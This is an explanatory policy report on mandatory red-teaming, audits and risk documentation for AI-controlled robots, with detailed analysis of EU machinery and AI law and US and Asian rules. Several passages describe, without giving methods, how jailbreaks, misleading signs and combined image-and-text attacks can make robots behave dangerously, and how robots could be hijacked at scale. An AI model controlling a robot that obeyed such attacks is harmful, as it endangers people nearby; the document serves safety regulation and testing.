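# Mandatory red-teaming, safety audits and pre-deployment risk documentation for robots

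## What are these three requirements, and why are they proposed for robots?

Red-teaming, safety audits and written risk analyses are ways to find out what could go wrong with a machine before people live or work beside it. Governments already require some mix of them from makers of cars and medical devices. Several groups of researchers want similar rules for robots that run on AI models, because manufacturers cannot fully specify in advance what these robots will do.

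One such machine is the Figure 03, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure. A person can tell it to "walk to the dishwasher and open it" or to "carry the bowls to the counter". Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the software that turns these instructions into movement, using three neural networks that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction and sets a goal. A faster one combines that goal with data from the robot's cameras, fingertip touch sensors and posture, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest runs 1,000 times a second and moves the joints to those targets while keeping the robot upright. In one demonstration, the robot closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full, and it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, completing a sequence of 61 actions without human help.

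Embodied AI refers to AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. Figure's software is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Other robots use a language-model planner, in which a model like those behind chatbots breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps, and separate controllers carry out each step. An engineer can read this plan before the robot acts on it. The layers of Helix 02 instead pass each other strings of numbers, which people can't read the way they can read a plan.

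### Why a caged arm is easier to check

A conventional industrial arm in a car plant repeats a path that an engineer programmed, so anyone can work out from the program where the gripper will be at a given moment. A fence keeps people away, and opening the gate stops the arm. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, cites trade-federation figures that put the number of industrial robots in operation in 2025 at about five million, though that total does not show how many use the newest AI models. Robot safety rules developed around conventional machines. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that the existing frameworks assume deterministic machines, which always respond to the same input in the same way, in controlled surroundings. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed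 121 studies and likewise found that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology.

Figure's balance controller illustrates the change. The company replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a network of 10 million parameters, which learned from more than 1,000 hours of human movement and then from practice in simulation. The robot may well fall over less often with the network, and the old code guaranteed nothing, since few people could understand all of it. But when hand-written code fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty line, and can reason from the code about situations nobody has tried. For the network, most of the evidence has to come from trials.

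Figure has published test results for a newer model, Helix 2.5. In September 2026 it put the model into 30 rented homes that the robot had never entered, to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. There was no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a human made the attempt a failure, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. These success rates measure competence and provide little information about danger. A robot that never finishes a chore could still be safe, and the rates don't distinguish an attempt that ended with a towel beside the basket from one in which somebody had to stop the robot.

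More trials would help, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, points out that a general-purpose model has too many possible behaviours for anyone to list or test them all. Users can also retrain or adapt such a model after buying it. Proposals for mandates start from the problem that nobody can check every movement, so regulators need other grounds for allowing a robot into a kitchen.

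### What each requirement can find

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a system behave dangerously. An ordinary test of a household robot checks whether it can load the dishwasher. A red team tests the robot on a wet floor, with a toddler behind the dishwasher door, or near a poster worded like an order. It also tries jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unsafe behaviour the tester was looking for.

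A red team can discover a failure in a robot that even its maker didn't know about. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which commercial robots inherited the jailbreak weaknesses of the language models inside them. It adds that an attacker could combine a scene and an instruction to get past defences built for only images or only text. A red team that finds no failures learns much less, since it may have looked in the wrong places.

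In a safety audit, someone other than those who did the work examines a product, its records or its maker's safety processes against stated criteria. Audits are particularly useful for catching gaps between what a company claims and what it does. Figure set the rules for its home trials and published the results itself. An auditor with access to recordings of the 420 attempts could check whether staff counted every intervention as a failure. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes NEO, a home humanoid made by 1X. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises that a company expert will supervise the robot remotely, at scheduled times, when a chore is beyond it. An auditor could compare that promise with the connection logs. Attacking the robot in a laboratory would settle neither question. However, if the audit criteria leave out children,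 a competent auditor can pass a robot that is dangerous to them.

The risk file is the written record, made before deployment, of a product's hazards, their estimated risks, the measures taken to reduce them and the risks that remain. Most of its value comes from compiling it, because the engineers have to go through the robot's use step by step and ask who could get hurt. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a humanoid for a bath, "nice and toasty". The robot could injure the resident without being attacked and while doing exactly what was asked, because old skin burns more easily than young skin and some residents cannot climb out of a bath by themselves. Someone working through the request on paper can spot that hazard before a prototype exists. Similarly, an engineer who lists only the places where the robot's hands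 might trap a child's fingers will miss the risk from a drawer it closes with its hip.

Risk documentation can also be wrong, because it may list a protective measure that only testing would show does not work. Some regulators therefore ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Red-team results can be part of that evidence, and an auditor can check that unfavorable results were included.

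### How much force the law can apply

A government that wants to impose any of these requirements has to decide who does the checking and whether a maker can sell a robot that hasn't been checked. The options range from lenient to strict.

Voluntary standards are the least binding kind of rule. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for service robots, and the engineers' association IEEE has a series on transparency, bias and human well-being. A company can ignore all of them unless a law or a customer requires them, and Perlo and colleagues think this limits what the IEEE series can achieve.

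The next levels are forms of conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale. In a self-declaration, the manufacturer carries out this assessment alone and is legally responsible if the declaration is false. Similarly, EU aviation authorities often accept a drone pilot's own statement that a flight poses little threat to people nearby.

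At the next level, an outside organisation does the assessment. In the EU this is a notified body, often a private company, that a member state has designated to do such assessments. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires one for certain kinds of machine. European law also has harmonised standards, which are technical standards that fall between voluntary and compulsory. When a maker follows one, the authorities presume that the product meets the matching legal requirements. A maker may choose another route, but then has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

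At the strictest level, nobody may sell or operate the product until an authority approves it. With type approval, the authority permits the sale of a design after checking a representative example. A licence can instead cover an operator. For example, pilots of autonomous drones in the EU must pass courses in theory and practical skill.

Lawmakers can also set stricter requirements for one part of a machine than for the rest. They tend to single out the safety function, which reduces a risk, such as by stopping an arm when a person comes near, and whose failure would raise that risk. On a caged arm, this may be just a switch on the gate that cuts the power. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot could make it fall on someone standing next to it, so it needs working balance control to stop safely. In the Figure 03, balance control is a neural network. Unless the maker adds a simpler backup,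 the safety function then depends on the kind of software that is hardest to check.

Deciding which checks to require is separate from deciding who must carry them out. A law could make red-teaming compulsory and still let the maker attack its own robot and declare the result. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading AI laws, has a five-step scale for audits that runs from no mention to a mandate for every high-risk use. Its scale for red-teaming ends at comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. A law could meet that last step, as worded, without involving anyone from outside the company.

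### Who wants mandates, and what they ask for

Perlo and colleagues make the fullest case for these requirements. They want national bodies to require that embodied AI systems pass safety evaluations and obtain certification before public use. Each system would come with a model card, a short public description of how the maker trained it, its scores on safety benchmarks, its protective measures and its operational design domain (the places, conditions and tasks it is designed for). A government could then make it illegal to use the robot outside that domain. Audits of manufacturers and developers would enforce the scheme. Requirements would rise with the risk, so a child's toy and a driverless limousine would face different tests and pass marks. Evaluators would measure, among other things, resistance to jailbreaks and how well behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the real world,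 so the proposal covers much of what a red team does.

They acknowledge that few suitable benchmarks exist, that consumer-safety laboratories that test materials and locking mechanisms are not equipped to evaluate a humanoid, and that it is unclear which regulator should be in charge. They also allow that regulation might be unnecessary if buyers reward safer products, as Apple's customers have rewarded privacy, but they expect the rush to sell robots to work against safety.

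Other papers propose some of the same requirements. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) recommends certification with third-party audits, validation in simulation and tiered levels of compliance, but warns that very strict standards could deter development. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, worry more about thousands of hijacked robots than about a clumsy one. They favour mandatory levels of security, and restrictions that tighten as a robot becomes more capable or its surroundings more sensitive. Makers would have to justify each capability beyond what the robot's job requires. They think that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that almost any restriction has an economic cost. They also doubt that inspectors could keep up with the number of robots on the market.

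Li and colleagues come closest to naming all three requirements together. In a section on future trends, they expect governance to demand "obligatory red-teaming, regular safety audits, and documented risk analyses prior to deployment". This one-sentence forecast appears in a survey that is mostly about attacks and defences. The paper by Perlo and colleagues is an argument, and its conference version, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (2025), appeared in the position-paper track at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Neither work tests whether such rules reduce injuries, for instance by comparing accident rates before and after a mandate.

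The survey also gives some reasons to be sceptical of these requirements. Li and colleagues call the development of principled red-teaming methods an open problem, and they want any requirement to match what research and industry can do. They also expect one-off evaluation to fall short for robots whose makers keep updating the model, and foresee continual red-teaming alongside monitoring during operation. A law that required checks only before deployment would therefore have to define which software updates turn a robot into a new product that needs checking again.

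## What will EU law require of robot makers from January 2027?

From 20 January 2027, makers of most robots sold in the EU will have to follow a new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. Every maker must write a risk file before sale, and some must also have an outside body assess part of the machine. The regulation does not explicitly require red-teaming, but one clause about hostile attacks will be hard to satisfy without something like it. Member states set the penalties, which can include criminal ones for serious breaches.

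### Which robots the regulation covers

The rules apply to powered machines with moving parts, so they cover factory arms, wheeled delivery robots and humanoids. A bare arm that can't do any job until someone builds it into a production line counts as partly completed machinery. Whoever builds the line has the full duties of a manufacturer.

The regulation doesn't cover machines specially designed for military or police purposes, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, or cars that need type approval. It would still cover a general-purpose robot that a police force buys, because the maker didn't design it for the police.

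The exclusion of household appliances is harder to apply. An appliance intended for domestic use is exempt if the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover it, and lawmakers give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example in the regulation's preamble. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so the maker of a home humanoid with Wi-Fi could argue that its robot is one because it does housework. The wording doesn't rule this out, but the argument looks weak for a machine that walks around carrying hot pans, and the preamble shows that lawmakers had mobile, learning machines in mind.

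### What goes into the risk file

Annex III of the regulation sets out the steps of the risk assessment. The maker first determines the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and any misuse that could result from readily predictable human behaviour. It then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from how severe the injury could be and how likely it is, and decides whether the risk needs reducing.

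A maker must first design out hazards if it can, then add protective devices against those that remain, and only then warn the user. For example, if a towel-folding robot would still work with a weaker gripper, its maker can't just warn users that the gripper could hurt a child's fingers.

For robots that learn, the assessment must cover hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour. The preamble extends this to software updates that the maker already plans. A company that plans to send its robots a new model every few months can document that plan, but it can't assess models it hasn't trained yet.

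Another general principle softens all of these requirements. If the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet an objective, the maker must come as close as possible. Makers of VLA-controlled robots may rely heavily on this principle, because nobody can yet show that a VLA model will behave safely in every kitchen.

The results go into the technical documentation, which under Annex IV must list the requirements that apply, the protective measure chosen for each, the remaining risks where appropriate, and test results. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the maker must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, its data, and how it was developed, tested and validated. The maker must keep the file for at least ten years and show it to authorities that give reasons for asking. Buyers get the instructions and a declaration of conformity but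 have no right to see the file.

Authorities can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software. This works well for a hand-written controller but less well for a neural network, because the regulation defines source code as something "understandable to humans" and the network's millions of parameters are not. An inspector who asked for the logic of a learned balance controller might get the code that runs the network but find out little about when the robot will fall.

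### Attacks, boundaries and logs

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires control systems to be designed so that hardware faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human mistakes do not lead to hazardous situations. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must also withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

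Perlo and colleagues reported that researchers have already jailbroken commercial robots, so a maker can hardly call such attacks unforeseeable. But the clause requires a result without specifying a test method or a maximum attack success rate. One company might spend a month attacking its robot through the cameras and microphone, while another spends an afternoon trying known prompts, and both could record their work as evidence. The clause also covers only third parties, so a maker would probably have to treat an owner who persuades their own robot to do something dangerous as foreseeable misuse.

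Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The movement space is fairly easy to enforce on a robot with a fixed base, for example with mechanical stops. The task is harder to define. "Tidy the kitchen" includes picking up knives, and the regulation contains no test for where tidying ends. Defining the task narrowly gives inspectors something to check but makes the robot less useful.

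Where relevant, these machines must also communicate to operators what they are about to do and why. A robot with a language-model planner could display its plan, but a VLA that passes strings of numbers between its layers would need an extra system to explain its movements, and the explanation might not match their real cause.

The regulation requires robots to log interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after sale, and to keep these records for five years. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and keep it for one year. Both sets of records are only for showing an authority, on request, that the machine complies. An injured person would have to seek evidence by other means, such as the revised Product Liability Directive.

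Section 1.1.9 covers corruption, meaning tampering. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate changes, and the robot must collect evidence when someone modifies its software. These rules fit attacks that install altered code. Section 1.2.1 fits jailbreaks better, because they arrive as speech or as text in front of a camera and don't change the code.

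A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of products with digital elements more generally. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026. From December 2027, they must also assess cybersecurity risks, test their products' security regularly and provide security updates. The Act mainly concerns flaws that let intruders into a device, and a model that follows a cleverly worded request may not have such a flaw.

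Industry groups asked for a delay to the machinery rules on tampering and attacks, so that they would start at the same time as the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, records the reply that no delay was foreseen. The technical standard for these rules, EN 50742, was due in October 2026, which would leave makers about three months to apply it before January 2027.

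### Who has to check the robot

Article 25 of the regulation sorts machines into three groups. Annex I, Part A, lists six categories that a notified body must always assess, including vehicle lifts and two kinds of machine-learning safety system. Part B lists older types of dangerous machine, such as circular saws and presses. Their makers can declare conformity themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Makers of all other machines assess their own products.

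The machine-learning entries cover systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". One entry covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. For built-in systems, the outside assessment is compulsory "in respect only of those systems".

A warehouse robot that moves boxes among workers might use a neural network to detect nearby people in camera images and trigger a stop. Detection is part of a safety function, so if the network counts as self-evolving, the maker needs a notified body to assess the detector and the stop. The notified body has no duty to examine the model that decides which box to lift or how fast to swing it. If the maker buys a detector that the supplier has already had certified, the robot doesn't need a new outside assessment just because it contains that detector.

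Suppose a VLA chooses every action of a two-armed robot bolted to the floor of a commercial laundry. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot, and a conventional circuit cuts power to the arms when someone steps within reach. The VLA can behave in far stranger ways than the warehouse robot's detector, but because it doesn't perform the stop, the wording of the regulation allows the maker to declare the robot safe without any outside check.

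That conclusion holds only if the circuit actually controls the dangers. If the robot handles hot irons and could throw one past the scanner's range, cutting the power when someone approaches does not protect people beyond that range. If the maker writes in the risk file that the VLA has learned never to throw things, or that it refuses dangerous instructions, the maker is relying on the VLA to reduce a risk. It is then hard to deny that the VLA performs a safety function. A walking robot with a learned balance controller raises the same problem sooner, because the regulation prohibits an emergency stop from creating additional risks and the robot from dropping anything it holds.

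So the maker can declare the laundry robot's conformity itself if conventional parts can handle every hazard that needs a protective device. Few humanoids are likely to pass that test currently. But the maker applies the test in its own risk file, and an authority may not read the file until after an accident.

Under self-declaration, the laundry robot still has to stay within its task and withstand foreseeable attacks, but the manufacturer verifies this itself. Self-declaration also leaves a gap in the logs, because the one-year record covers only safety systems. After an injury, investigators might learn exactly when the circuit cut the power but not why the VLA reached for the iron.

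This arrangement gives makers a reason to put a simple, testable stop around a complicated model, which is good engineering. It also spares notified bodies from judging a whole VLA, which they have no agreed method for doing. But no independent body examines the robot's least predictable part before sale.

The European Commission can change this without a new law by adding a category to Part A. The category must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Robots controlled by VLAs could plausibly meet both of those conditions. The Commission must also consider accident data, which is limited. The Commission says its current study of dangerous machinery concentrates on accidents at work because the European database that includes injuries elsewhere was incompatible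 with the study's other sources.

### Does a frozen model "evolve"?

The warehouse robot needs an outside assessor only if its detector has "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation doesn't define. Most neural networks learn during training and are then "frozen", meaning their parameters don't change while the robot works.

Intertek (2025) reads the law broadly and says that frozen models count. On this reading, the law covers what a system can do as a result of learning, whenever the learning took place. A network that recognises people it has never seen before is unpredictable in a way that a switch isn't. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain from this reading.

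The regulation's preamble supports the narrow view because it excludes "software incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can no longer learn. Other passages refer to a machine's "learning phase" and to the evolution of its behaviour over its lifetime, which also suggests change after sale.

However, the same sentence of the preamble also describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and a trained detector is not programmed in that sense. The preamble includes opacity and dependence on data among its reasons for requiring outside assessment, and both apply to a frozen network. The broad reading therefore fits the purpose of the rule better, while the narrow one is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving".

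Under the narrow reading, the warehouse robot falls outside Part A. A detector sold separately would still fall under Part B, which lists devices that detect people, and would need assessment by a notified body unless harmonised standards covered it fully. If the robot's maker built the detector in, there might be no outside check.

The Commission is writing a guide that should help. It has released the cybersecurity chapter, which its expert group endorsed on 5 November 2026. The drafting group had not yet fully approved the chapter on AI safety functions, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an account of the work by the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions. The Commission's guide won't be binding, so a court may still have to decide.

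### What the notified body does

A maker who needs outside assessment can choose between three procedures. One is type examination (module B), in which the notified body studies the technical documentation and tests a representative specimen. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the maker ensures that production matches the approved design. Another is unit verification (module G), in which the body examines each individual machine. This suits one-off installations. If no standard exists, the body decides which tests to carry out.

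Full quality assurance (module H) is the procedure closest to a safety audit. The notified body assesses the maker's system for designing, making and testing its machines. The maker submits its written procedures, including which tests it runs and how often, and the technical documentation for one model of each category. The audit team must include someone with experience of the technology and must visit the maker's premises. It reviews the documentation to see whether the maker can identify which requirements apply and carry out the necessary checks.

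After approval, the body audits the maker periodically and may also make unannounced visits, during which it can test products if necessary. The maker must report planned changes to the quality system, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment.

For a robot maker that keeps changing its software, auditing the process may be more practical than examining each version. An auditor could check whether engineers repeated the person-detection tests after every update and what they did about failures. But module H sets no interval for the periodic audits and doesn't require the auditor to attack the robot. A company could have well-organized procedures for running weak tests. Notified bodies have also missed serious problems in other industries, including medical devices.

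### When an update makes a new robot

A physical or digital change after sale triggers a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which the regulation defines narrowly. The maker must not have foreseen or planned the change, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also call for extra protection, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

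If a hospital retrains a delivery robot to also serve hot soup, a use the maker never planned for, a spill could scald a patient. If preventing this requires wiring a new sensor into the robot's stop system, the hospital becomes the legal manufacturer and has to assess the robot again. If an insulated bowl is enough, the hospital doesn't take on this role. A private owner who substantially modifies their own robot for their own use also doesn't take on a manufacturer's duties.

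The maker's own updates mostly fall outside the definition, because the maker planned them. This matters for companies like Figure, whose robots can behave quite differently after getting a new model. The original risk assessment should have covered the update, and the maker remains responsible for keeping later units of the product in conformity. No notified body checks updates to a self-declared robot, but if the robot has a type-examination certificate, the maker must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity and get additional approval for it.

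### The missing standards

Harmonised standards could turn these general duties into quantitative tests. For humanoids, the most relevant work is at ISO, which is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO has also been revising its service-robot standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, before VLAs existed.

Following an ISO standard gives a maker the legal presumption of conformity only after European standards bodies adopt the standard and the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision to publish such references under the new regulation. Reviewers were checking about 670 older machinery standards for gaps, and the Commission expected to add restrictions where those standards didn't cover new requirements such as AI safety.

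Participants at that meeting disagreed about guards, an issue that directly affects robots without cages. France pointed out that the regulation appears to require physical barriers against some hazards, while a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, would allow other solutions where guards aren't practical. Some participants replied that guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution.

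The lack of standards forces the maker of a Part B machine, such as a press, to go to a notified body. The laundry robot isn't in Annex I, so its maker can self-declare even without a suitable standard, but then has to work out for itself how to demonstrate safety.

### What remains of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to add a second set of duties. Three of its articles come closest to red-teaming. Article 9 requires continuous risk management for high-risk AI systems, including tests against metrics chosen in advance. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including against adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. Article 55, the most explicit of the three, requires companies to carry out and document adversarial testing of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk, mainly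 the largest models.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They "shall apply by 2 August 2028", the day the AI Act's own rules start to apply to AI in other regulated products.

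These acts will cover only AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The laundry robot's VLA probably counts as a safety component under the AI Act, which includes any component whose malfunction would endanger people. But for AI in products, the product must also need outside assessment. If the maker can self-declare the robot, its VLA isn't high-risk by this route, and the new requirements won't apply to it. This condition was in the AI Act from the beginning, so the omnibus didn't create the gap.

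Some parts of the AI Act still apply to robots. A robot that recognises people's emotions could be high-risk because of that use, under rules that start in December 2027. The Act also still applies directly to surgical robots that count as medical devices. Article 55 still applies too, because it covers the company that supplies the model, whatever machine the model is used in. If a robot's planner runs on one of the largest language models, the developer of that model must have tested it against attacks, but not necessarily in a robot. A smaller VLA trained by a robot company may not fall under Article 55.

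### Was it right to move machinery out?

The main argument for the change is that it avoids duplication. In the omnibus's preamble, the European Union accepts that the two laws might overlap. The maker of the warehouse robot would have had to meet two sets of requirements for the same detector, and about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. The standards and authorities needed for the AI Act were also late. *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, from the British research institute BISI, agrees that the omnibus resolves the double regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

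The change also leaves in place the Machinery Regulation's requirement, from January 2027, for outside assessment of learned safety functions.

The best objection to the machinery exemption is in the omnibus's own preamble, which says the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them" because it deals with AI-specific problems, such as unpredictable behaviour and attacks on models. The preamble then lists three provisions that already let companies include the AI Act's checks in their existing risk and quality systems. If those provisions work, machinery makers needed an exemption less. BISI also sees the omnibus as a retreat from the EU's "regulation-first" approach to digital policy.

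Another objection is that penalties under the Machinery Regulation could be much lower in some countries than in others, because each member state sets its own. The AI Act, by contrast, sets maximum fines for the whole EU, which are €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the high-risk rules.

The content of the delegated acts is a bigger risk than the date, because AI in other products gets the same deadline. It is not yet clear whether the acts will require a maker to attack its own robot or only to document that it considered attacks. If the Commission misses the August 2028 deadline, Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act won't apply to machinery in the meantime.

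## What do the United States, China and other countries require?

Outside medicine and road traffic, which have their own laws, the United States, China, Britain, South Korea and Japan do not require anyone to red-team a robot before people use it. Britain requires makers to write a risk assessment, and South Korea requires outside certification for robots that travel on pavements. The United States and China rely mostly on voluntary standards and on powers that officials use after something goes wrong. China plans binding standards for humanoids, but none is in force.

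| | Must anyone test the robot adversarially? | Must anyone outside the company check it? | Must a risk analysis exist before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | No | Usually, but for electrical safety | No general federal rule; a voluntary standard calls for one |
| US homes | No | No, except for children's products | No |
| China | No | No; robot certification is voluntary | No humanoid-specific rule in force |
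| Britain | No | Only for a few listed kinds of machine | Yes |
| South Korea | No | Yes, for robots on pavements | For AI uses classed as high-impact |
| Japan | No | No | In effect, for industrial robots without fences |

### American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specific to robots. It applies its rules on machine guards and on cutting power during maintenance, and where those don't cover a hazard, it uses the general duty clause of a 1970 law. This clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To penalise an employer under it, OSHA has to show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

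Suppose a VLA-controlled laundry robot in Ohio throws a hot iron at a worker. OSHA's general duty clause would apply to the laundry's owner, as the worker's employer, but not to the robot's maker. The clause covers only recognized hazards, so the owner could argue that nobody in the trade knew a robot might do this. The clause is therefore weakest against failures that nobody has seen before, which red teams are meant to find.

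OSHA can cite industry standards as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it. The main one is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, from the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group. The standard is voluntary, and OSHA can't fine anyone just for ignoring it.

The new edition, the American version of ISO 10218, is 403 pages long, up from 162, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. It treats safety as a property of the whole application, meaning the robot, its task, the workspace and the people nearby. If a company moves an arm from sorting boxes to feeding a press, someone has to assess the risks again. That job falls mainly to the integrator, the firm that sets up the robot for a particular use. The standard also classes cyber threats as safety risks for the first time, so an employer whose robot is hijacked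 will find it harder to claim that the hazard was unknown. It doesn't cover how the maker trained the robot's AI.

A separate technical report, TR R15.108, gives non-binding guidance on analysing the hazards of walking robots, which fall over when they lose power. According to Robot Today, a falling robot can hit someone, drop its load, or damage its battery and start a fire. An employer who buys a humanoid can read about these dangers in advance, which should make it easier for OSHA to treat them as recognised hazards.

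One widespread outside check in American workplaces is electrical certification. OSHA generally requires a recognised private laboratory to certify electrical equipment before employees use it. The laboratory looks mainly for risks of shock and fire, and doesn't have to test how a VLA responds to a misleading sign.

Some states go further than federal law. California requires employers to have a written injury-prevention programme that includes procedures for finding hazards when they bring in new equipment. This programme is the closest thing to a risk file in American workplace law, although the employer writes it and doesn't have to send it to anyone.

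A good argument for putting these duties on employers is that the owner of the laundry knows where people stand and what they carry. But the owner knows little about the model inside the robot, and OSHA can't make the maker hand over its test results before the sale.

### American homes

OSHA's rules cover only workplaces, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates robots bought for the home. The CPSC doesn't approve products before sale. It can write a mandatory standard for a type of product, but it must by law rely on a voluntary standard if that would reduce the risk adequately and most companies are likely to follow it. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026), an opinion piece by an AI governance specialist, reports that the agency had no mandatory standard for consumer robots that use AI as of March 2026. Without one, the maker of a home humanoid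 doesn't have to produce a test report, a certificate or a risk file.

Children's products are an exception. A toy robot for six-year-olds has to go to an independent laboratory to be checked for hazards such as small parts and lead. A humanoid sold for general use doesn't need this testing, even if it is strong enough to carry a full laundry basket. The toy tests wouldn't reveal much about a humanoid anyway, since they weren't designed to examine an AI model's decisions.

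The CPSC has more power after a product is sold. A company must report to the agency within 24 hours of learning that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency can then negotiate a recall, or order one after a hearing. For a robot, the remedy might be a software update.

Ingold thinks this system suits products that stay much the same after they leave the factory. He notes that the CPSC has acknowledged in its reporting that products which learn from their owners can develop hazards that a test before sale would miss. This is a reason to want more than the CPSC can do now, but also a reason not to rely on a single compulsory test. The agency's powers after sale cover a robot whose behaviour changes after an update, but they depend on somebody noticing the danger, and often on somebody getting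 hurt.

Ingold proposes an assessment before sale, with requirements that get stricter from smart speakers up to humanoids in care settings. He accepts that this would add costs and could disadvantage American companies against competitors from less regulated countries, and he thinks new federal rules are unlikely in the near term.

### Why AI laws mostly miss robots

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* points out, and many of the binding rules come from states. The best-known state laws regulate the companies that develop the largest AI models, not robots as products. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law that also requires outside audits of those developers.

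California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which is probably far more than a robot company uses for a VLA. It is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a robot scalds one care-home resident would fall far below that threshold. The developer of a large language model used as a robot's planner has duties under this law, as under the EU's AI Act, but neither law requires the developer to test the model in a robot.

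Other state laws have different targets. Colorado's 2024 AI act, for example, requires risk management and impact assessments for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. States that want to write rules for robots may also face opposition from the federal government. Ingold describes a Justice Department task force, created by executive order, to challenge state AI laws. The Senate, however, rejected a ten-year moratorium on such laws.

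### The ban on new foreign robots

The US government restricted some robots in July 2026, but on security grounds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. New models of these robots can't get the authorisation companies generally need to import or sell wireless devices, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026).

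The listing covers connected ground robots that weigh more than 1.9 kg, sense their surroundings with equipment such as cameras or laser scanners, have a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and run navigation and perception software. Most humanoids fit that description. To count as American-made, a robot needs domestic parts that make up 65% of its component cost, and the FCC plans to raise this to 75% in 2029. The listing could therefore block a new model from an American company that relies on imported motors. There are exceptions for federal purchases, and companies can ask the Department of War for conditional approval, which takes four to eight weeks.

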